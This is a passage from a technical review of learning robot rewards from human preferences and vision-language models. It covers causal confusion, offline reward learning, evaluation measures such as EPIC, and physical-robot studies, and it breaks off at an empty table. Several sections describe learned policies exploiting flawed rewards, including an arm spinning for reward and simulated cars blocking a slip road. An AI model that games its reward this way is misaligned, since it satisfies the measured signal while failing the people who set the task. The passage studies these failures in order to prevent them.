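The first two rows are the best evidence on whether a model can replace a person, because Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a person's judgments of success or failure. Training with RoboReward produced 64% of the improvement that training on the person's judgments did on the monkey task, and 88% on the drawer task. Training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model trained for robotics, produced 7% and 44%.

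Liang and colleagues ran the other two tests and used the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Robometer made this error less often. Robometer also determined when each attempt was over, so people only had to reset the scene. These tests didn't compare either model with a person, so they don't show whether a person's rewards would have worked even better.

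Starting from pretrained policies kept training on the bowl to 45 minutes or less, although it still required new rollouts. Robometer can also score existing recordings, which suits a team that already has them and wants to avoid new trials. On an SO-101 arm, which was not in Robometer's training data, offline reinforcement learning from a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations succeeded 2.4 times as often on average with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative.

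### Progress is not taste

Vision-language models are most useful when nearly everyone would agree on the answer and it is visible in the images. They can label months of recordings that would tire a person, and nobody has to wait at a screen while a program retrains its networks.

Pretrained vision-language models are less useful for learning what a particular person likes. Suppose one robot lowers the toast gently onto the plate and another drops it from five centimetres. If both count as expert demonstrations, Robometer's target for the final frame is 1 in both cases. Its artificial comparisons don't help, because they contrast the right task with the wrong one, or a video played forwards with one played backwards. Robometer could learn to prefer the gentle robot only if the people who scored its training data had given the other one a lower score.

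People care about more than whether the robot completes the task. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to tag each preference with a reason, such as safety, smoothness, predictability or legibility (how easily an onlooker can tell what the robot intends). It then adds the reward learned from these answers to a task reward, which seems a sensible split.

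A vision-language model can supply some of these preferences from common sense. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to drive in a nail by hitting it with the hammer's handle. To avoid this, it chooses among reward formulas by how well each predicts a vision-language model's comparisons, instead of by how often the task succeeds. The model can help here because almost everyone holds a hammer the same way. The model can't infer from common sense whether a particular household minds the gripper touching its toast. A person could add that to the task description, but PLARE's three frames might still miss the moment of contact.

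If a general reward model overlooks tears, every robot trained with it may learn to tolerate them, whereas one annotator's oversight affects only one robot. Using several models doesn't necessarily help. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that should have put an onion in a pot but placed an egg on it instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the competing models all gave it 4 or 5. This example was chosen to showcase the paper's own method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that models can agree on a wrong answer. When they do, a reward ensemble's disagreement gives no warning. Training a reward on such answers can cause reward misidentification even if the reward predicts every one of them correctly.

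### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A team can let a model answer the easy queries and save people's time for the rest. In *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), a small vision-language model measures how well each image in a segment matches the task description, and the segment with the higher total is labeled as preferred. The program then checks this label against the reward model it is training, using two thresholds on the cross-entropy loss to decide what to do next. With thresholds of 0.7 and 2.3, for example, it would act as follows.

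| Reward model's probability for the label | Loss | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | Keeps the label |
| 30% | 1.20 | May ask a person |
| 5% | 3.00 | Reverses the label |

A person labels as many of the doubtful pairs as the budget allows. The program uses these labels to train both the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model, which should improve later labels. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, the method needed about half as many human labels as earlier methods to reach similar success.

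In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), the same researchers report needing 50% to 80% fewer reliable answers, and 75% to 90% fewer when they reused the adapted model on related tasks. Those answers can come from a person or from a larger vision-language model, so the figures don't directly measure how much of people's time the method saves.

The method can also miss mistakes that both models make, because the reward model learns largely from the small model's labels. If both ignore tears, the loss is low, the program keeps the wrong label, and no person sees the pair. A team should therefore also show people some randomly chosen pairs on which the models agree, including pairs in which both attempts succeed, because general reward models can already separate many successes from failures but have learned little about which success a particular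 person would prefer.

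## Why can a reward that predicts people's choices teach the wrong behaviour?

Suppose the plate stands to the right of the tray in every recording of a robot serving toast. The closer the slice gets to the plate, the further right the arm has swung. Progress is 0 when the slice is on the tray and 1 when it is on the plate. Swing is 0 when the arm is over the tray and 1 when it is over the plate. The reward model scores a trajectory by where it ends:

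total reward = w₁ × progress + w₂ × swing

If one attempt ends with 0.9 for both features and another with 0.4 for both, their totals differ by 0.5 × (w₁ + w₂). People's answers can therefore determine the sum of the weights, but not how it is split between them. If the sum is 4, every split gives an 88% chance that a person prefers the first attempt. The choice of split changes the comparison only for behaviour that nobody recorded.

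| Behaviour | Progress | Swing | Reward with weights 4 and 0 | With 2 and 2 | With 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the toast | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the toast on the tray and swing far past the plate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A policy trained on either of the last two rewards would score highest by swinging an empty spatula, as it would under any reward that gives swing more than a third of the total weight. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. The two features are equal in every recording, so each answer changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero, they end up at 2 each, which gives swing half the total weight.

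A reward can fit the recorded preferences but teach the robot something people didn't want, which is called reward misidentification. A common cause is causal confusion, in which the robot is rewarded for something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

### Why held-out pairs miss the problem

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs held out of training. If these come from the same recordings as the training pairs, progress and swing rise together in them too, and all three rewards in the table predict the answers equally well. Even if the two features point to different winners in 1% of the held-out pairs, a reward based entirely on swing can still be right 99% of the time.

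Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). One robot had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, producing 324 trajectories that ranged from excellent to useless. A scripted labeller compared every pair, 52,326 in all. The researchers then trained a policy for a million steps on the reward learned from these comparisons and compared it with the policy trained on the true reward.

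| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | Learned reward earned by the true-reward policy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97% | 45 | 3 | 10% | 83% |
| Feed | 98% | 277 | 124 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch | 93% | 17 | 10 | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning was so fast that even this small weight gave it a high predicted reward.

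In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant features would not have solved this, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter for feeding.

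The two columns of learned reward rule out poor policy training as the explanation. If the training algorithm had failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would have earned more learned reward than the bad one. Training did fail this way on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. The learned reward there was roughly right, giving the good policy 816 and the newly trained one 191. A team without a simulator can make a similar check by scoring a successful demonstration and a failed rollout with the learned reward, though it needs the failed rollout first.

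More comparisons of the same kind helped much in only one of the three tasks. Going from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success from 6% to 60% at feeding but only from 4% to 10% at reaching, and success at scratching stayed at about 1%.

### What makes it worse

Irrelevant inputs give the reward model more ways to go wrong. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, rotation speeds and other features that didn't affect the true reward. The policy performed better as they removed more of these features.

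Removing too much information from the reward model's inputs can also teach the wrong behaviour. When the feeding robot's reward model couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant information. A policy that couldn't observe the food still reached 99% when trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore feed someone without tracking the food, but the reward model needed to observe the food to learn what feeding was. Similarly, a reward model that receives only a gripper's position can't learn that people dislike torn toast, although a policy with the same inputs might learn to avoid tearing it.

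A reward model can also fail to learn the right rule even when its inputs contain all the necessary information. To count as a scratch, the tool had to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from its last contact and not press too hard. The model didn't learn this rule from its inputs, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. But an engineer would have to think of such an input for each task, which gives up part of the advantage of learning the reward.

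When the labeller made mistakes by choosing at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model's held-out accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect labeller, but the policy did far worse. In one of these tests, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding comparisons with the same share of mistakes seemed to make the policy worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

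Wrong answers did less harm in Yang and colleagues' test of features learned from recordings than in Tien and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because the policies in Yang's test also learned from recordings, whereas those in Tien's could try anything in a simulator.

### How training leaves the recordings behind

Each change to the policy makes high-scoring behaviour more common. At first, this is mostly the better behaviour in the recordings, where the learned reward is accurate. Eventually the policy reaches states that people never compared. The learned reward is too low for some of these states and too high for others, and training steers the policy towards those where it is too high. In the toast example, the reward with weights of 2 and 2 is accurate for every recorded attempt, but it keeps rising as the arm swings past the plate.

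Tien and colleagues measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and other changes that don't affect which policy is best. In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states used for reward learning (0.21 versus 0.23), but further from it on the states that the policies reached during training (0.71 versus 0.60).

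Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the recorded states, but the policies did even worse. The researchers had trained a network in advance to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and they subtracted a penalty when the two looked different. The policies apparently learned to exploit errors in this second network as well. The researchers didn't update the network, so the result doesn't rule out other penalties, such as the pessimism used in offline learning.

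### When there are only recordings

A robot trained with offline reinforcement learning is unlikely to learn to swing past the plate if no recording shows that movement. The failures in the table above came from policies that were free to explore a simulator, so they probably exaggerate the danger for a robot that learns only from recordings.

But offline learning doesn't correct the reward. If somebody moves the plate to the left, a robot rewarded for swinging right may carry the toast to an empty part of the table. Since learning involves no new rollouts, nobody will notice the mistake until the robot is in use. Even then, the robot can perform well with a wrong reward, because some recordings produce a good policy even when every reward is set to zero.

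Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark for this problem with six small tasks on a grid. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In the recordings, successful agents go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. But an agent rewarded for calm water can earn reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour in the recordings but not in the final test. To imitate data from robots whose failures are expensive, the researchers limited poor rollouts to 10% of the recordings.

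Their remedy, IMPEC, gets more comparisons out of each answer by keeping a ranked list of rollouts:

1. Choose the recorded rollout whose place in the list would teach the reward model most.
2. Ask the labeller to compare it with rollouts already in the list until its place is clear.
3. Work out how it compares with all the others from that place, and train on those comparisons too.

With 15 rollouts in the list, the program can start by asking how a new rollout compares with the middle one, and each answer halves the places where it could go. Four answers place the new rollout and provide 15 comparisons. The method relies on consistent answers, because one mistake can put the rollout in the wrong place and produce several wrong comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the error rate low in their experiments and list sensitivity to errors as a possible weakness.

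IMPEC had a higher average score than ordinary reward learning on all six tasks when both methods used the same total number of answers (300 or 600, depending on the task). On the task with lava to avoid, IMPEC scored 17.7 and ordinary learning scored 8.7. However, each average came from five runs, and only one of the six differences was significant at the 5% level. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary learning failed six times, a difference that could still be due to chance. Ordinary learning needed 1,500 answers to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

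Choosing individual pairs by information gain failed six times out of 25, the same as choosing them at random. The toast example suggests one possible reason. Suppose a pair shows one robot serving the toast without swinging and another swinging without serving. If half the members of a reward ensemble put all their weight on progress and half put it all on swing, they make opposite predictions and the program asks about the pair. But if training leads every member to split its weight evenly between progress and swing, they all predict 50%, information gain is zero, and the program skips the most useful question.

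IMPEC is also limited to pairs that the recordings contain. A scripted labeller made the comparisons. Chen and colleagues learned the reward only from recordings, but then trained the policies by trial and error in the simulated grid. The benchmark therefore tests reward learning without new rollouts, but not policy learning without them.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

In the 2017 training loop, the policy and the reward model are trained together, so new comparisons can correct each mistake in the reward soon after the policy starts to exploit it. A good final policy may therefore depend on earlier versions of the reward model that have since been replaced. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the final reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

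McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah with 2,000 scripted comparisons, and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but made new policies trained on the final reward worse. They suggest that a well-trained policy mostly produces good segments, so the labeller rarely compares poor behaviour with slightly better behaviour. A new policy starts out poor, and the reward gives it little reliable guidance on how to improve.

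This problem matters when a team wants to reuse a reward with a new arm or a better algorithm, and when it learns from recordings, where every policy starts from a frozen reward. If nearly all the recordings are successful demonstrations, the reward may provide little information about how to recover from a mistake, such as letting a slice slip half off the spatula.

Reward ensembles helped in a simple grid with two rooms, where the original policy mostly stayed in one room and barely explored the other. A single network sometimes assigned very high rewards to places in the barely explored room, and some new policies went there and scored close to zero. Averaging the rewards from five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have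 shown the benefit.

Retraining a policy is an easy way to test a learned reward in a simulator, but on a physical robot, training from scratch by trial and error could take thousands of rollouts. A team with recordings can repeat offline training, which needs only computation. However, the new policy will also stay close to the recorded behaviour, so this test may miss reward errors on behaviour unlike the recordings.

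### Collecting more varied pairs

The most direct solution is to find behaviour in which the features don't occur together. In the toast example, somebody could move the plate to the left and record a few more attempts. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), changing the scene can help where correcting the robot doesn't. When a laptop and a cup were always in the same places, no model could learn from corrections to the robot that the laptop was what mattered. After the laptop moved, a model that represented how objects relate to each other learned roughly the right feature. Moving a plate takes seconds, but each new attempt still requires robot time, and somebody has to suspect that the plate's position could mislead the reward model.

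The recordings used to train a reward model also need to include bad behaviour. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) examined three leading reward models for robots and found that they gave high scores to unsafe, clumsy and superficially successful behaviour that people would penalise. The models had trained mostly on successes, and even a modest amount of real bad behaviour improved their agreement with people. Teams often delete recordings of failed attempts, so keeping them is an easy first step. Deliberately recording hazardous attempts, however, may damage the robot.

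Safety measures can make this shortage worse. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, showed people simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. They point out that a robot with a safety filter would show only acceptable behaviour, so people could never reject unacceptable behaviour.

Their method starts from demonstrations and tries to identify the features the person neglected. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it away from a laptop but forget about a bystander. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance from the bystander, and assumes that irrelevant objects such as an apple have a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the bystander, so choosing queries by information gain produces pairs that differ in that distance. The program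 also tells the person to concentrate on the distance from the bystander. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the same researchers had asked for new demonstrations instead.

In simulation, with a scripted labeller, the method recovered the true reward 13% better than standard active query selection after five queries. Twelve people then answered ten queries for each of two tasks, and both the better starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward. Answering queries was much less physically demanding than guiding an arm by hand (3.8 compared with 31.7 in an earlier group's ratings), but overall workload was not significantly lower.

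The researchers gave the people in this study an advantage by telling the program which feature was neglected instead of having the program identify it. Also, when people are told to look at one feature, their answers no longer show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved during the first few such queries and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the program learns. The method also needs a list of features in advance, so it would probably not have revealed that the feeding robot's reward was based on a direction instead of a distance.

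### Asking about the improved policy

If a policy learns to swing an empty spatula, people can correct the reward as soon as they compare that swing with a rollout that serves the toast. Under weights of 2 and 2, the reward model predicts only a 12% chance that a person prefers serving the toast, so the reward changes a lot when the person chooses it. But if both rollouts come from the faulty policy, both show an empty swing, and the reward model learns much less from the comparison.

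In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare the current policy with a separate reference policy, which needn't be very good. Their method, PBRR, learns a correction to a hand-written reward. PBRR is designed to leave that reward unchanged where it agrees with the labeller. Where they disagree, PBRR lowers the rejected trajectory's reward in preference to raising the chosen one's. In a traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a slip road so that slower traffic couldn't join the motorway. Comparing this behaviour with more ordinary driving shows what to correct in the reward.

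PBRR matched or beat all the alternatives in four simulated settings: traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid. The repaired rewards could also train new policies from different random starts, the test McKinney and colleagues called for. But in the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when it was trained for longer than it had been during the repair. A program gave all the answers instead of people, and none of the tasks involved a robot arm.

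Tien and colleagues had less success with new comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten rollouts from the latest policy and compared them with each other and with all the original trajectories. The reward still predicted held-out answers well, but the policies performed poorly. So comparing new behaviour with old doesn't guarantee that the reward will teach the right behaviour. Perhaps the many original comparisons outweighed the new ones, or the reward model still couldn't represent the right rule.

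This would also be a lot of work without a script. Even with the smallest starting set of 40 trajectories, each round would have taken 445 comparisons, for a total of more than 22,000. At 90 seconds each, the 500 rollouts would take 12.5 hours on a physical robot, not counting those needed to improve the policy between rounds. A team using a physical robot would have to compare each new rollout with only a few old ones, preferably including a successful attempt, and retrain the policy offline.

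### Asking for a reason

Many ordinary comparisons leave open why a person preferred one behaviour, unless the person gives a reason, such as "I chose this one because the toast reached the plate". In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this ambiguity with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. An ordinary reward model predicted 98% of the answers to similar pairs, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours.

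Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and uses a pretrained language model to turn the reason into a direction in the same space. It then splits the trajectory's numbers into a part along that direction and a remainder. If the reason points along the first of two numbers, for instance, (0.8, 0.3) splits into (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.3). Each part contributes to the reward, and the stricter version of the method mainly minimises

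−ln P(the answer, using only the part along the reason) + λ × (difference between the remainders' rewards)²

The first term trains the reward model to predict the choice from the stated reason. The second term discourages predictions based on anything else, and λ sets how strongly.

With only the picking task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and fit every answer, because the reason doesn't specify what "larger" looks like. The researchers also trained it on a placing task in which the larger cube was always blue. The same reason applied to both tasks, so size explained the answers better than colour did. Accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose to 82%, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on the same two tasks.

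More comparisons without reasons were a poor substitute. The table shows accuracy on picking with swapped colours, after training on both tasks.

| Comparisons per task | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 73% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% |

People wouldn't have to explain every choice. Accuracy was still 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons. The less strict version of the method reached only 63% even with all the reasons, but it did better than the strict version when several different reasons applied and the background colour was misleading. A team would have to choose between the two versions without knowing in advance what might confuse its reward model.

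Policies trained offline on the new rewards also did better in the colour-swapped tasks. In a different set of simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs had a 0.92 correlation with the success of the resulting policy. This supports testing reward models on pairs recorded under changed conditions, such as with the plate on the other side, instead of on a random sample of the same recordings.

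ReCouPLe needs no extra rollouts if the recordings already contain suitable tasks. How much human effort it requires is unknown, because a program supplied both the answers and the reasons. The program's reasons were always relevant, but a person might give a vague reason, or mention the plate when they actually chose because of a tear in the toast.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people explained their choices in 350 queries about a simulated off-road robot, and the reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers also tried regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes between steps and required no human effort. Three annotators then compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy produced it. These are the results with the larger of the two weights tested for the learned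 reward.

| Reward model trained on | Success | How often annotators preferred the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 73% | 80% |

People's reasons for their choices made the robot's behaviour much more popular, but so did regularisation, which didn't require any reasons. The robot also received a handwritten task reward throughout, and the study included no deliberately misleading feature, so it doesn't test whether human reasons can prevent causal confusion. The results still suggest trying regularisation before asking people to explain hundreds of choices.

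## How well do the learned rewards work on real robots?

Researchers mainly evaluate a learned reward in four ways: they check how well it predicts answers held out of training, measure its distance from the true reward, count how often the resulting policy completes the task, or ask the user about the robot's behaviour. A robot could do well on any one of these measures and still do its task badly.

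### What each yardstick can miss

Held-out preference accuracy takes no robot time to measure, but it can be high for a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour, as it was for the feeding robot. It also may not rank reward models correctly. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) compared several reward models in a simple simulated game in which a robot pushes three blocks into a zone. One model ordered 75% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained with it never got a block close to the zone. Another ordered only 71% correctly, yet its policy did nearly as well as the best policy trained on the same recordings.

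EPIC compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it because a bad policy doesn't reveal whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. A good policy may also behave differently once its surroundings change slightly. The calculation has two steps:

1. Adjust each reward R(s, a, s′), which the robot earns for going from state s to state s′ with action a, to

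   R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where the program draws S, A and S′ at random. This cancels any addition of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), which wouldn't change the best policy.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. The distances that Tien and colleagues measured correspond to a correlation with the true reward of about 0.9 on the states used for reward learning, but only about 0.3 and zero on the states that the policies reached.

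Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much a robot can lose by following the wrong reward. *STARC* (2023) objects that this limit isn't scaled to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the limit is 5 points and that gap is only 4, even the worst policy falls within the limit. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy in the same order. The random draws in its first step take the reward model outside its training data, where *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that its values are inaccurate. On a physical robot, the biggest obstacle is that EPIC needs the true reward, and a team that could write this down wouldn't need comparisons.

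Task success is easy to count, but it usually doesn't measure how the robot did the task. A robot that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle has succeeded, even if it has crushed the chips. The user's judgment can account for this, but only for what the user can see. If the person who trained the reward also grades the result, they will probably miss any tears in the bag that they overlooked the first time.

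### Peeling with a knife

Peeling an apple with a knife is a good test of learning without a simulator, because the way fruit deforms and splits is hard to simulate. The blade slips if it is too shallow and cuts into the flesh if it is too deep. There is also no obvious formula for how good a peel is. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a physical seven-joint Kinova arm to peel apples.

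A person steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving objects in three dimensions. They recorded 50 peeling strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, which used up about 33 potatoes. Guiding the arm by hand was faster, at 14 seconds per stroke instead of 46, and the peels were nearly as good. But every replay of the hand-guided movements failed, because the researchers couldn't recover how much the arm had yielded to contact during recording.

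The base policy copies the recorded strokes. It receives greyscale and depth images from two wrist cameras and readings from a force sensor, and gives ten commands per second. A separate controller adjusts the joints 500 times per second to keep the contact stable. Without the force readings, success on potatoes fell from 80% to 60%, a difference of only one attempt out of five. With colour images instead of greyscale, the policy failed every time, perhaps because it relied on the look of the skin instead of the shape underneath.

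To improve the peels, one expert judged the recorded strokes by scoring them, without comparing pairs. The expert labelled the thickness of the peel about twice per second, using six categories, and gave each whole stroke a score from 0 to 9 for its length, smoothness and general appearance. Fixed tables turned both judgements into numbers between 0 and 1. For an apple, the reward at each step was

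0.85 × thickness reward + 0.15 × whole-stroke reward

unless the thickness reward was below 0.1, in which case it counted alone. A slightly thick piece (0.8) of a long, thin peel (1.0) therefore earned 0.83. A piece that was far too thick earned nothing, however good the rest of the peel looked.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these numbers from the sensor readings and the robot's action. On strokes held out of training, it put more than 90% of pairs in the right order. They then froze the base policy and trained a small network to correct it:

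final action = base action + correction

The correction learns the difference between the base policy's action and the recorded one. Each recorded step has a weight proportional to exp(β × reward), so the robot copies the steps with the highest reward most closely. This method is similar to advantage-weighted regression and needs no new rollouts. The table shows the results over five attempts per policy, where a score above 3 counts as success.

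| Policy | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Finetuned on both judgements | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Finetuned on thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Finetuned on whole-stroke scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |

The improvement in success comes from only two more apples and one more potato, so the higher scores are more convincing. In a separate test, the final policies also succeeded in all ten attempts with each kind of produce, including cucumbers. Adding a correction network doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because the same network usually did worse than the base policy, and never better, when it learned from only one kind of judgement. Training one with equal weights for every step would still have been useful, much like the zero-reward test for offline learning.

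The policies also worked on some produce that they had never peeled. Over ten attempts each, the apple policy succeeded on pears 90% of the time, the potato policy on daikon radishes 80% and the cucumber policy on zucchini 50%. Zucchini look the most like the produce in training, but Lin and colleagues suspect that the zucchini's firmer skin and softer flesh change the forces on the knife. The policies failed on produce that was less similar to what they had trained on, as when the cucumber policy tried to peel an apple.

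This is strong evidence that a robot can learn quality from human judgement without a simulator, but it isn't evidence for comparisons, because the expert gave scores. Scores may have worked because the expert had pictures of each category and judged concrete things such as thickness and length. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores, but Lin and colleagues didn't test which would have worked better here.

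### Learning acrobatics in a simulator

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025, revised 2026), Merk, Geles and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and flew them on a real 220-gram quadcopter without further training. They could do this because a drone in flight touches only air, and engineers have good equations for how it moves. The main task was a continuous powerloop, in which the drone flies one vertical loop after another.

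Their method, REC, allows for uncertainty in the reward. A reward ensemble gives each trajectory a mean total reward m and a standard deviation σ, and the Bradley-Terry model gives way to

P(person prefers A) = F((m_A − m_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If trajectory A is ahead by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 92%. If both are 3, it falls to 68%. REC also adds a bonus to the reward where the ensemble disagrees, so the drone seeks out behaviour that the reward model is unsure about. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense when crashes cost nothing.

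Training took 30 million steps. At the real drone's rate of 50 commands per second, that would be about 167 hours of flying, much of it by policies that couldn't yet complete a loop. In the simulator, training took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the time one person spent giving 1,000 answers.

When a script labelled the comparisons, REC's policies earned on average 88.4% of the handwritten reward earned by policies trained directly on it, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary preference method. Each average comes from three runs, which varied a lot. The handwritten reward is also a questionable measure of what people like. When a person compared pairs of simulated flights, their choices agreed with it only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities the handwritten reward misses, such as smoothness and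 timing. They are probably right, but they didn't report showing the person any pair twice, so some of the disagreement may come from the person's inconsistency.

On the real drone, all four kinds of policy flew continuous loops: those trained on the handwritten reward, on scripted answers with REC, on scripted answers without REC, and on a person's answers. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for the policies to work on the real drone, but the flights don't show which reward was best. Merk and colleagues don't report how many flights they made, and they didn't have people compare the results. A second manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight, is better evidence for preference learning, because the drone learned it from a person's answers without any handwritten reward.

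People watching a drone can judge the shape of its path but can't see how hard its motors are working. Merk and colleagues add that a flight can look better or worse depending on the camera angle, so a reward learned from one view may partly reflect that view.

### A different robot or camera

A new arm changes the images that a reward model receives, even if the toast lands in the same place. Representation-aligned preference-based learning, or RAPL, uses people's answers to teach a network which details of an image matter. In Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, the labeller ranks three videos, and the network learns to place the best one closer to the second-best than to the worst:

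P(this ranking) = exp(−d₁₂) / (exp(−d₁₂) + exp(−d₁₃))

Here, d₁₂ is the distance between the best and second-best videos, and d₁₃ is the distance between the best and the worst. If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 88%. The program calculates these distances by matching the videos' frames with optimal transport. It then rewards the robot for producing images that match a video of good behaviour, so the network doesn't have to learn a reward from scratch from the answers.

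Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a simulated Franka arm that had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 scripted rankings, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly the same as with the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on as many rankings succeeded at most about 10% of the time. RAPL's success rate was 58% with 50 rankings and 45% with 25. RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations to match, which the ordinary reward model did not. But other methods that matched demonstrations using standard image features also succeeded at most about 10% of the time, so the rankings clearly helped.

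The researchers then used the reward learned from Franka videos to train a simulated Kuka arm. It did about as well as it did with the true reward, while the alternatives almost never succeeded. The learned reward was somewhat less accurate on the Kuka, where its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.47, compared with 0.59 on the Franka. In a simpler game, when a reward learned from a robot with a short stick was used for one with a longer stick, success rose from about 60% to 80% because the longer stick made it easier to keep the objects together.

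Mattson and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They trained reward models on recordings of three simulated robots, including many poor attempts, and tested them on a fourth. Learning from ranked triplets led to poor policies, while 5,000 ordinary comparisons worked much better. Sorting 600 recordings into 18 groups by quality worked almost as well and would take far fewer judgements, although here a script did the sorting. The triplet method may have done worse than RAPL because of the poor recordings or because it replaced optimal transport with a simpler measure of distance. Even the reward learned from comparisons taught the robot to push in as many blocks as it could at once and gave it little reason to return for the rest.

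The physical tests of RAPL used only one kind of robot. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a Franka arm on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks. It learned to complete the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked, such as touching the inside of a cup or the tines of a fork. The user ranked 20 triplets of videos per task, and the researchers used the reward learned from them to rank another 200 automatically. They then trained the policy directly on these rankings, without a simulator or reinforcement learning, to make preferred movements more likely than under the original policy.

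The user graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 different arrangements of each task. The table shows how often it was good.

| Task | Original policy | Ordinary reward, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
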